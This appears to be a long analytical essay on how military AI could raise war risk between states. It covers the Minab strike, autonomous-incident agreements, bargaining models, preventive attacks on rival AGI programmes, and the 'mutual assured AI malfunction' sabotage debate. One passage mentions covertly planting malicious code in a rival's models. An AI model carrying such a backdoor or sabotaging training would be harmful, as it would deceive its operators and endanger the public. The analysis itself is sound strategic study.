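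On that first day, two American cruise missiles hit a primary school in Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and Iranian state media gave a higher figure. The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring Iranian naval base. People briefed on the military's preliminary findings told The New York Times (2026) that officers had worked out the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data.

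Accounts differ on why nobody caught the error:

- **A lost note.** An analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the people choosing targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises.
- **Ignored warnings.** CNN's sources said officials disregarded repeated alerts about old intelligence for the sake of "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) repeats their account).
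- **Too much trust in Maven.** Bloomberg's sources said Maven recommended the site and some staff relied on its recommendations too heavily. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts.
- **Human failure.** The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people, since public information and satellite images showed a school.

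These accounts are mostly consistent. People left a wrong entry in a database, software passed it on as a target, and people approved it. The accounts differ mainly on how much the software contributed, and the Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October. Lawfare reasonably argues that AI spreads the effects of bad data faster and further.

Even at that speed, the targets could have been checked. Reviewing 1,000 targets for ten minutes each takes 167 hours, which seven people on duty at all times could do in a day. Comparing old and new satellite images thoroughly, at two hours per target, would require about 83 people on duty. The American armed forces could have supplied enough people for either. In September Central Command, which ran the campaign, reportedly tightened its procedures and began to use AI to verify intelligence as well (The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*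 (2026)).

A war against a much weaker country is a poor test of most of the claims about great powers. Iran could not match American targeting, so the two sides' systems never drove each other to act faster. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to use when it was losing, and the school strike happened after the war had begun, so it could not have started it. China would put far more pressure on American computers and communications than Iran did.

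The campaign is better evidence about errors. If American forces could choose 1,000 targets in a day in Iran from files years out of date, they could do the same in China, where a wrongly listed site might turn out to be part of the nuclear forces. China could also respond to such a mistake in ways Iran could not.

### Rules for encounters between machines

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment, set out signals for ships to use, and had the two navies meet regularly to discuss problems. Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model. States would agree on how their uncrewed ships and aircraft behave near one another, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult when something goes wrong, perhaps over a hotline. Horowitz and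 Scharre also suggest marking machines to show how autonomous they are and keeping them out of some areas.

Under the proposal, a rival could check compliance by watching whether a boat kept its distance, without seeing the code. This avoids the usual difficulty of verifying software, which *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) also stresses.

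Such an agreement would fill a gap. Shugart points out that what the Russian fighter did to the American drone in 2023 would have broken the 1972 agreement if the drone had carried a crew. General maritime law is not much of a substitute. According to CGSR (2025), a report from the Center for Global Security Research, it is unlikely to consistently deter misuse of uncrewed vessels.

Horowitz and Scharre discuss a rule that autonomous systems should fire only if fired upon. This would guarantee that nobody shoots only if everyone followed it and no sensor ever erred. If two machines following the rule meet 100 times a year, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per meeting of wrongly detecting an attack, the chance of an exchange of fire is about 2% a year. A rule that kept the machines further apart, or made them retreat before shooting, would do more good.

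The record of similar agreements is mixed. The United States and China signed maritime agreements in 1998 and 2014, but dangerous encounters continued. It is unclear how well the existing arrangements would work, according to SIPRI's *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia* (2023). India and China had agreed to avoid firearms along their disputed border. Their soldiers still fought there in 2020, but mostly without guns, which CNAS thinks probably kept the death toll down.

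Such rules would help most with accidents in peacetime, when both sides want to avoid a fight. They would do little to slow a war once it began. Before World War I, the law required submarines to warn merchant ships before sinking them. A submarine that surfaced to give the warning was an easy target, so Germany abandoned the rule during the war. An autonomous boat that had to hold its fire until an enemy shot first would also be vulnerable, and its owner would have much the same reason to abandon the restriction.

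## Misjudging who is stronger

A government in full control of its forces may still start a war because it expects to win. If its opponent expects to win too, each will demand more than the other is willing to give. AI could make such conflicting expectations more common, because nobody can reliably measure how much military strength it adds.

### When both sides expect to win

Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, a war would do each of them damage worth 10, and each puts its own chance of winning at 70%. Each expects war to yield 70 − 10 = 60 and will accept no less in a settlement. Their demands add up to at least 120, so no division of the prize satisfies both. If they agreed that the chances were even, each would settle for anything above 40.

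More generally, let state A put its chance of winning at $p$ and state B put its own at $r$. No deal exists when

$$p + r - 1 > c_A + c_B.$$

The left side measures excess confidence (0.4 in the example), and the right side is the total cost of the war (0.2). If war cost each country 60, there would be room for a deal even if both were certain of victory, because each would value war at only 40. Mistakes about conventional strength are therefore most dangerous when leaders expect the fighting to stay limited.

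Fearon asks how sensible leaders could disagree so much about who is stronger. National pride may mislead them, or their staffs may draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is so complicated. But he argues that fully rational states with the same information would reach the same estimate, so such states can disagree only if at least one has private information, meaning facts about its forces, plans or resolve that its rival does not know.

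His example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty, provided it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how much its own army had improved. Telling the Russians this would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe it, and revealing Japan's plan would have ruined it. Japan attacked and won. The better-informed side started this war, so good intelligence on one side is not enough to keep the peace.

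A state may also misjudge how much fighting would cost its rival. Suppose A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and that war would cost A 10. A doesn't know whether war would cost B 10, in which case B will concede up to 60, or 30, in which case B will concede up to 80. B will concede 60 in either case. If A demands 80 instead, it gets either 80 or a war worth 40 to it, which is the better choice if A thinks B's costs are probably high. AI adds to this uncertainty because drones may lower B's costs by an amount A cannot observe.

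Uncertainty does not always lead to war. Gartzke's reply to Fearon, *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining a single war to explaining why a coin landed heads. If Gartzke is right, AI could make wars more frequent without anyone being able to tell which ones it caused.

### Why AI strength is hard to measure

Intelligence agencies can count ships and missiles, but AI "escapes easy counting" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Rendall et al. warn that two sides might go to war with both believing their chances are good.

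Computing power is the easiest part to estimate, because large data centres need a lot of chips and electricity. Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, explains that even an exact figure would not be enough, because a country may operate data centres abroad, outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips are doing, and better algorithms get more out of the same hardware. Suppose an agency knows a rival's total computing power exactly, but can only estimate that the rival's armed forces use between 5% and 20% of it, and that their algorithms are between half and twice as efficient as the agency's own. Its highest estimate of the rival's effective military computing power is then sixteen times its lowest.

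Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track two new measures. "National Inference Compute" is the rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality, and "Compute Mobilization Latency" is the time it needs to redirect its computers to a national purpose. Both would improve on counting chips, but neither would measure how effective the AI is in combat.

Test scores are a poor guide to how well an AI system will perform in war. Eric Drexler argues in *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that systems which excel in controlled settings often fail catastrophically when an adversary is trying to defeat them. Even without an adversary, the Pentagon's Maven system did far worse in bad weather. Another difficulty, described by Pruet and colleagues, is that a small difference in ability can have a very large effect. If a military trap looks attractive until the seventh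 step, a planning system that looks six steps ahead falls into it, while one that looks seven steps ahead avoids it. The two systems might score almost the same on an ordinary test.

Armed forces are therefore unsure of their own strength as well as their rivals'. A report in The Republic of Agora (2025) argues that the United States cannot confidently rely on AI weapons to deter an attack unless it can predict what they will do. According to AI Frontiers, opposing military AI systems will probably first meet in a real conflict, where miscalculation is almost certain.

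This matters more because secrecy tends to make states overrate themselves more often than they underrate themselves. Suppose two states each have ten equally useful secret AI programmes, and each has discovered four of the other's. If each estimates its chance of winning as its share of all the programmes it knows about, it will get 10/14, or 71%. A careful analyst would allow for undiscovered programmes, but would have to guess how many there were.

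Enthusiasm may have the same effect. Schneider, who helped design the cyberattack wargame, writes that people tend to overestimate any new technology. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes a cycle of too much trust followed by too little. This cycle could affect expectations of victory as well as nuclear warning. If both armed forces are in the early stage, each may overrate how much its own AI will help. Once disappointments have made them too sceptical, there should be more room for a deal. The risk would therefore be highest in the first years of use, though Horowitz stresses that there is hardly any evidence yet on how AI affects stability.

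Doubt can also make leaders cautious, because those who accept that nobody knows how AI will perform in battle have a good reason to avoid war. Fearon notes that a technology that makes both total victory and total defeat more likely can make war less attractive to states that care most about survival.

### Why states hide their strength

Many weapons lose value once a rival knows about them, as secret access to an enemy's nuclear command system does. Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal* examines when revealing one is still worthwhile. Suppose a secret AI system raises a state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 75%, and each side would still lose 10 by fighting. The state now wants at least 65 of the 100 at stake, but its rival thinks the chances are even and will concede no more than 60. If the state reveals the system and the rival cannot counter it, both will accept a deal that gives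 the state between 65 and 85. If the rival can bring the state's chance back down to 55%, the range is 45–65. Even the best deal in that range gives the state no more than it would expect from going to war with the system still secret, so it has no reason to reveal it.

Green and Long find that states are more willing to reveal a capability when it is not unique and when the rival may struggle to counter it. The second condition often doesn't hold for AI. A rival that has seen a drone swarm in action can study how the swarm moves and train software to defeat it, probably much faster than it could build a new class of ship.

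Governments sometimes reveal weapons on purpose. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the American F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as case studies. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests partial disclosure, in which a navy shows that it can hit ships at a certain distance but keeps the technical details secret. An armed force could likewise show what its AI does without revealing the model, although a rival might suspect that the demonstration was staged.

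Holmes recounts that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennae crowded onto their decks, looked more formidable than American ships that carried better missiles out of sight in their hulls. He also warns that a weapon kept too secret may perform worse than its own government expects, because crews never get to practise with it. According to a report carried by The Republic of Agora (2024), revealing a secret weapon during a crisis may have little effect or unintended consequences unless the government has planned for it beforehand.

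AI might also make secrets harder to keep. Pruet and colleagues suggest that it could work out hidden facts from public information. If both sides learned more about each other, their estimates of who is stronger should move closer together. But a state could also make a military discovery inside a data centre, where no outsider would see it. Better knowledge can also encourage an attack by making a state more confident of winning.

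### The missile gap and faith in the offensive

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Khrushchev encouraged the belief by boasting. By late 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a few launchers and that the United States was ahead.

AI Frontiers uses the missile gap as a warning about AI, but in that case Americans underrated their own strength, the opposite of the mistake in the 70% example. In the bargaining model, underrating yourself makes a deal easier. The danger came later and less directly, after the United States built more missiles in response and the Soviet Union, now clearly behind, put missiles in Cuba.

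Americans misjudged Chinese AI on a small scale in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. R1 was better than they had expected from China, and commentators called it a "Sputnik moment". Americans could test R1 because DeepSeek had published it, but they cannot test a military model on a secret Chinese network, and satellite images don't show what a model can do.

Before 1914, many European leaders believed that railways and fast-firing artillery gave the attacker a decisive advantage. According to AI Frontiers, this belief helped drive the rush into war, but the same technologies then helped the defenders and produced four years of stalemate. AI Frontiers describes a similar belief today that AI favors whoever strikes first in every kind of conventional war. In Ukraine, though, drones have often made attacking harder, because soldiers who gather for an assault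 are easy to see and hit.

Fearon gives faith in the offensive a smaller role in 1914. European leaders had lived at peace with the same weapons until that July, so this faith alone cannot explain the war. He thinks it narrowed the range of possible deals, so that relatively few steps, such as mobilising troops, were enough to commit both sides to war. Exaggerated faith in AI could do the same in a crisis over Taiwan, even if it had done no harm in quieter years.

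### Attacking while an advantage lasts

A state that believes AI has put it ahead may be tempted to attack before its rival catches up. Burdette and his colleagues at RAND count this opportunism as one of their six routes to war. The advantage gives the state a reason to attack only if it is decisive and likely to fade, and if the state wants something enough to fight for it.

Suppose two states evenly split something worth 100, and one suspects that AI has raised its chance of winning a war for all of it from 50% to 75%, though AI may have made no difference. If that state would lose 10 from the fighting itself, attacking is worthwhile only if it is more than 40% sure that the advantage is real. If it would lose 20, it has to be more than 80% sure, and if it would lose 25 or more, attacking is never worthwhile. Expected losses would be far higher in a war that might turn nuclear, so leaders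 would also have to be confident of keeping the war limited.

The state could wait and negotiate better terms if its advantage were permanent, but because the advantage may be temporary, the rival may offer concessions now and take them back later. This is a commitment problem, which *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* describes as a greater danger in competition over AI than private information.

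Leads in AI may well be short. Pruet and colleagues note that many groups are not far behind the few countries that produce the best models, and Rendall and colleagues cite writers who think espionage would soon erase any lead. But a short lead may end before a country's armed forces can use it. If a country's models are nine months ahead and its army needs two years to build them into weapons, then by the time those weapons are ready, the rival will have had equally good models for fifteen months. Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it. An advantage in adoption takes longer to build and lasts longer, but rivals can also notice it more easily, because it involves new units, exercises and equipment.

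A state's aims affect the risk of war at least as much as its advantage does. The United States leads in AI and mostly wants to keep East Asia's borders and alliances as they are, so it has little to gain from using a temporary lead to attack China, unless it fears what China will do after catching up. The same advantage would be more dangerous if it belonged to China, which wants control of Taiwan, or Russia, which wants to redraw borders in Europe.

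For now, AI probably gives a slight advantage to states that defend the existing order. Cheap drones also help them resist an invasion, though not a blockade. But these states can also attack, as the United States attacked Iran in 2026, and China sees itself as the defender over Taiwan because it regards Taiwan as its own territory. An overconfident defender can also help cause a war by refusing to compromise, as Russia did in 1904.

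### The CSIS crisis games

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes one of the few experiments on whether uncertainty about a rival's AI makes people escalate. In early 2023, researchers ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. The players made decisions for Green State, a fictional nuclear power whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State.

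The researchers randomly assigned players to two groups. Both received the same briefing, except that only one group was told the extent of Purple's AI capabilities. The game had three rounds, and Purple followed a script that became more aggressive whatever the players did. In the first round, players faced a crisis and each chose three responses from a list of 24. In the second, Purple struck an airfield and a naval base on the ally's territory, killing four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked Green's satellites, warning radars, airfields and ports, and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

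| What CSIS compared | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of first responses | More of the mildest choices (10 against 4) | More mid-level choices (23 against 14) | No |
| Preferred targets | Data processing and decision-making | Weapons | No |
| Expected risk of nuclear escalation | Similar | Similar | No |
| Military response in round three | Limited strikes | Heavier conventional attack | Yes |

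Players who did not know Purple's capabilities argued that they should "escalate to de-escalate", using a stronger conventional response to make up for their uncertainty. In the first round they had also wanted more surveillance of Purple, though some worried that Purple would feel threatened. CSIS suggests that probing a rival's AI to reduce uncertainty could itself cause inadvertent escalation.

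The one positive result is weak evidence. CSIS reported at least six statistical comparisons, including separate ones for nuclear risk in the second and third rounds. If AI made no difference, six independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result about a quarter of the time. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so one persuasive person could have influenced many of the choices.

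The negative results are no stronger, because an experiment with 14 or 15 players per group can reliably detect only very large differences, such as 20% of one group escalating compared with 70% of the other. CSIS concludes that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, but an experiment this small could easily have missed a dangerous effect. It also could not test whether misjudged strength starts wars, because Purple attacked in every game.

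### Whether faster progress would be safer

Sarah Kreps argues in her chapter of Kreps and colleagues that the most dangerous time is the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which she defines as a system that can reason, learn and plan by itself across many fields. A faster transition would leave states less time to assume the worst about one another. Once AGI arrives, she thinks it could help leaders anticipate how others will interpret their actions, especially if rival governments ran simulations with shared assumptions.

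Her argument depends on governments being able to track each other's progress through published test results, the scale of computing, and what companies disclose about their models. She accepts that a state that discloses more than its rival may put itself at a disadvantage. She also assumed in 2025 that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and progress since then has been closer to Brundage's much shorter timetable.

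Brundage thinks speed is itself the danger. Companies and countries skip precautions when they race, and he points out that companies once allowed months for outside testing of new models but now often allow only days or weeks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have policies that let them relax their safeguards if competitors do. Cold War rivals had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and set up ways to talk to each other, but he warns that AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months, and that a state might feel it had to strike before it had reliable information.

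Kreps's argument that faster progress is safer depends on how much it raises the yearly risk of war. If the ambiguous period lasts 20 years with a 1% risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18%. Shortening the period to three years lowers the total only if the yearly risk stays below about 6.5%.

This assumes that the danger ends when AGI arrives, and Kreps's own comparison with nuclear weapons casts doubt on that. She attributes the crises over Korea, Berlin and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but they all came after the atomic bomb. Relations became steadier only later, once both sides had secure forces and better ways to communicate.

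Kreps and Brundage both want more transparency, so the main question is whether it can last during a race. Competition pushes companies to publish impressive results, as DeepSeek did, but it also gives them and their governments more to hide. Kreps's view would gain support if outside estimates of American and Chinese AI became more accurate as progress sped up, and Brundage's would if disclosures became less detailed, testing periods kept getting shorter and serious accidents became more common.

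A better crisis game could also help decide between Kreps's view and Brundage's. Uninformed players struck more heavily in the CSIS game, which fits Kreps's view, but the game did not vary the speed of AI progress. A new one could use four groups, with progress either fast or slow and the rival's AI either visible or hidden. If players escalated more under fast progress even when they could see the rival's AI, that would support Brundage's view. To reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70% in the share of players who escalate, each group would need about 90 people deciding alone.

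## Attacking before a rival's AI pulls ahead

Two states can agree about who is stronger and still go to war if both expect the balance to change. Before 1914, some German generals wanted to fight soon because they thought Russia was rearming and would be too strong to beat by about 1917. A government that expected AI to give a rival a large military advantage would have a similar reason to attack while its chances were still good.

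### How large a decline has to be

The commitment problem behind preventive war is that a rising state cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it is stronger. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) credits Robert Powell with the standard example of how this problem can lead to war even when neither side has secrets from the other.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, and whoever wins a war keeps all of it for good. The declining state has a chance $p$ of winning now and $p - S$ from next year on. War costs it $c$ a year, and it values anything it gets next year at $d$ times what the same thing is worth today. An income of 1 a year for ever is then worth $1/(1-d)$, so fighting now is worth

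$$\frac{p-c}{1-d}.$$

If the state waits, the most its rival can offer this year is the whole prize. From next year on, the rival will concede only what the state could expect from fighting with its reduced chances. Peace is therefore worth at most

$$1 + \frac{d(p-S-c)}{1-d}.$$

Multiplying both expressions by $1-d$ and comparing them shows that the declining state fights if

$$dS > (1-d)(1-p+c).$$

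With $d = 0.9$, $p = 0.5$ and $c = 0.2$, the right side is 0.07, so a fall of about 8 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough. If $d$ were 0.8, the fall would have to be about 18 points. Patience (a higher $d$) makes war more likely because a patient government cares more about the years in which it will be weak.

The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. In the first example, a fall of 30 points in one year leads to war, but a fall of 3 points a year for ten years does not, because the state never loses enough in any one year to make fighting worthwhile. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether AI changes the military balance suddenly or gradually.

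### Why all-out nuclear war does not pay in this model

If $c$ is greater than $p$, the declining state would do better to concede everything and get 0 than to fight. The formula no longer applies, because it holds only when the state would rather fight next year than concede everything. An all-out nuclear war would destroy far more than any disputed prize is worth, so no shift in power makes it worth starting. Preventive motives can lead to nuclear war only if leaders believe that survival is at stake or if a smaller attack escalates.

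Patell and Guest call using AI to threaten another country's survival "trampling", and they think some governments might risk nuclear war to prevent it. In the model, life under the rival's domination then has a negative value, $-x$ a year. Suppose nuclear war does 2 a year in damage, each side has an even chance of winning, and the loser lives under the winner's domination. Even a leader who is certain that peace will bring domination from next year should fight only if $x$ is above 4, twice the yearly damage from the war. A leader who puts the chance of domination at 50% should never fight, because war carries the same risk and does far more damage. A dictator who expects to lose power, and perhaps his life, might put $x$ that high even if few of his citizens would.

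Limited attacks are easier to justify. If the loss from nuclear war is 100 and the loss from permanently falling behind is 10, an attack that ended the rival's AI programme for good would be worth up to a 10% chance of nuclear war. But an attack on data centres would probably only delay the programme. If the rival doubles its computing power every year, destroying half of it gains about one year. With a yearly discount factor of $d = 0.9$, a one-year delay avoids only a tenth of the loss, so it is worth at most a 1% chance of nuclear war.

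A leader who put the chance of escalation at 0.5% when it was really 5% would go ahead with the attack. The attacker would also have to keep attacking to hold its rival back. If each attack had a 3% chance of leading to nuclear war, ten attacks would together have a 26% chance.

### Acting on a forecast

AI has not yet shifted the balance between great powers this much, but $S$ is an expected fall, which a government can foresee long before any actual fall. With the values in the first example, a government that saw a 30% chance of a 30-point fall would expect to lose 9 points, which is enough for war. Any chance above about 26% would be enough. The war would be fought to prevent a fall that probably would not have happened, and it could begin while AI was still intermediate.

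Forecasts of a decisive lead have already influenced policy, even though no country had such a lead at the time. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The resulting strategy was to do everything possible to stop China from building it first. The United States has relied mainly on chip export controls rather than force, but these controls may themselves give China a reason to fear decline.

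*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash of RAND, is the most direct study of the danger. It examines whether the race for AGI could tempt states to go to war. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, quotes the study's four variables: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. The first three correspond roughly to terms in the model. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for the first country to develop AGI.

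A version of the study under another title, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, analyses three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. The formula suggests why. A state with a monopoly might have an 80% chance of winning a war that would cost it only 0.1 a year. It would then fight to prevent a fall of just over 3 points, whereas a state with even chances and higher costs would fight only over a fall of 8 or more.

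The closest historical parallel is reassuring. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it, although some prominent people urged it to use the advantage. The monopoly was of limited use because the early arsenal was small and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Europe. The American public had also just come out of a world war. A country with a monopoly on AGI might face fewer of these obstacles, or it might find, as the United States did, that a war would still bring heavy losses.

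Import AI concludes from the RAND study that explaining AI to leaders could raise the risk of war, if a belief in very powerful AI makes preventive attack more likely. But leaders who know little about AI are more likely to believe exaggerated claims about it. A briefing that described the delay between building a model and gaining military power from it could make them less anxious, even if it also convinced them that AI was important.

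### A balance of sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers will not let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. They expected that if one country tried, the others would sabotage its AI projects by covertly interfering with training or physically damaging infrastructure. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction" and hoped the threat would discourage anyone from trying, much as the threat of retaliation discourages nuclear attack.

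In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney divides the argument into three steps and estimates how likely each is if the earlier ones hold. He treats the United States as the leader and China as the attacker, but notes that Russia may have more reason to attack because it cannot otherwise compete.

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects a unilateral American lead in superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
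| China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down to avoid a world war | 60% |

Multiplying the three gives a 25% chance that sabotage works as its supporters hope. The same figures give a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down ($0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$). Delaney's numbers are one researcher's guesses, and much of that 17% could be cyberattacks that never lead to war. But if the numbers are roughly right, even someone who takes the strategy seriously should expect about two such failures for every three successes.

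RAND researchers replied that the threat is not believable. Mazarr summarises their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence before anyone struck could stop the attack, so the threat might make countries hurry. The result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr adds that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards, because peace in the Cold War depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, not on a standing threat to launch one.

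Part of this reply applies only to missile strikes. The possible attacks Delaney lists range from cyberattacks and covert sabotage, such as paying criminals to cut cables, through assassinations and missile strikes, to nuclear explosions high above the United States that would wreck its electronics. China could try cyberattacks or sabotage without hitting hundreds of sites. It might also plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so, which could leave the United States unable to trust its own AI for military work.

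Delaney also thinks a threat can deter without a clear threshold. Nobody has defined what a Russian aircraft must do before a NATO country shoots it down, but Russia is still more careful than it would be if there were no such risk. An attacker could start with minor sabotage to show what it won't tolerate and leave time to negotiate. This may work, but only if the victim recognises the sabotage as a warning. If the attacker hides its role well enough to avoid retaliation, the victim may not know what it should stop doing, or may blame an accident on its rival.

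Shared dangers might instead give the two countries a reason to cooperate. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) analyses the race as a series of games and finds that adding risks such as misuse of AI, AI that pursues the wrong goals, and the spread of the technology could create conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. Cooperation may therefore depend largely on how much leaders worry about AI itself compared with each other.

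### What an attack could achieve

Data centres are large and easy to find. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that adversaries who want to harm a rival may increasingly target them. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attack shows that data centres are now practical military targets. It is much weaker evidence about preventive war, because Iran was already at war with the United States and was not trying to slow American AI research, and neither host country has nuclear weapons.

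Mazarr and Delaney disagree about whether an attack on a great power's AI could do enough damage. Mazarr counts hundreds of targets, while Delaney thinks computing power is still concentrated enough to sabotage fairly easily. Both could be right, since a few sites may train the best models while many others could take over some of the work. A country that expected attacks could move training underground or spread it over more sites. Delaney notes that this would be slow and expensive, so the fear of attack might slow the country's AI programme a little even if nobody attacked.

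A lagging state has less reason to attack if it can steal the leading state's models or quickly build similar ones, because it may never fall far behind. But a stolen model still needs chips to run on, and China has fewer than the United States. A Chinese leader could therefore have a model as good as the American one and still expect China to fall behind in how many copies it can run.

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate the other by inventing AGI. The inventor would still have to turn AGI into wealth and military power, and using it for some tasks may cost too much or not work at all. In the model of preventive war, slow adoption spreads the declining state's loss of power over several years, which can keep each year's loss below the threshold for war. It also gives that state time to see whether its fears were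 justified.

Mazarr makes a similar argument about superintelligence, which he expects to emerge unevenly through many small steps. If he is right, no single step would give one country complete dominance, so none would justify an attack. AI has advanced very quickly since he wrote, which weakens his case a little. But his argument depends mainly on how fast AI changes the military balance, and so far that balance has changed much more slowly than the models have improved.

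Leaders may also doubt the forecasts. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's methods can lead to superintelligence. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but does not guide Chinese AI work as it does Silicon Valley's. Mazarr writes that, according to most reports, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. These views make a Chinese attack less likely for now. They could also make a change of mind more dangerous, because a government that recognised the threat late would have less time to try alternatives to attacking.

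### The record on nuclear programmes

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the nearest precedent for attacks on AI projects. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied cases between 1941 and 2000 in which states attacked, or considered attacking, the nuclear programme of a country without nuclear weapons. Such attacks were more likely if the two countries had fought before, the target was highly autocratic, and their foreign policies differed widely. All three conditions would apply to an American attack on China, which fought the United States in the Korean War.

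In the most relevant case, American officials considered striking China's nuclear programme in 1963 and 1964, before its first test. A State Department study argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks, and the United States let the test go ahead. China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons then, though it could now. No great power has attacked another's nuclear programme since the Second World War, which suggests that the threat to AI projects is smaller than the three conditions imply.

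Iran's experience gives less reassurance that attacks would stay limited. The computer worm Stuxnet, which analysts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged Iranian centrifuges without starting a war. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and eight months later they began a much larger war. This fits the earlier point about delay, because an attacker that has only set a programme back may decide to attack again.

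In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain why attackers may also choose the wrong target. They show that if a state can see exactly what its rival is building, the threat of preventive war deters the rival from arming, and there is peace. If the state cannot see this, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret, so the state may attack without firm evidence. The more effective such attacks are, the more likely they are to hit a country that was not arming, because the threat has already deterred most countries that might have armed. Debs and Monteiro give the example of the American invasion of Iraq in 2003.

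AI is harder to monitor than a nuclear programme, because a satellite can find a data centre but cannot show what its chips are doing. A state that relied on the threat of sabotage would therefore often have to act on suspicion, and Debs and Monteiro expect mistaken wars in that situation.

### What officials and advisers said in 2026

The question became public in late summer, when Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official, recommended in a CNAS report that Washington rehearse when and how it might act to prevent a Chinese AGI. He also advised preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China developed it first. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, drew attention to the most extreme option, an attack on Chinese data centres.

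A Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), describes the argument that followed. Stokes accepted that such strikes could lead to full-scale war and said that American agencies should work out what intelligence they would need before taking extreme measures. William Hartung, an arms analyst at a Washington watchdog group, called it reckless to risk war between nuclear powers over what a data centre might be used for. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, wrote that China should treat a strike as a declaration of war and retaliate against targets including the American mainland, and said his aim was to deter an attack.

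Neither Stokes nor Hu speaks for a government, and official policy has been calmer. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, which led to the dialogue they agreed on in September. But Rendall and colleagues quote Trump declaring that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and claiming that the United States leads and will keep leading. If both leaders believe this, the American president has no reason to fear decline, while the Chinese leader has more.

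### Making an attack less attractive

Karl Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues sets out three ways to avert attacks on AI projects. A state can make an attack less likely to succeed by hiding, hardening or spreading out its facilities. It can threaten retaliation, or it can make peace more attractive, for example by sharing technology or showing what it is doing. The threat of retaliation is credible against a missile strike but weak against sabotage, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

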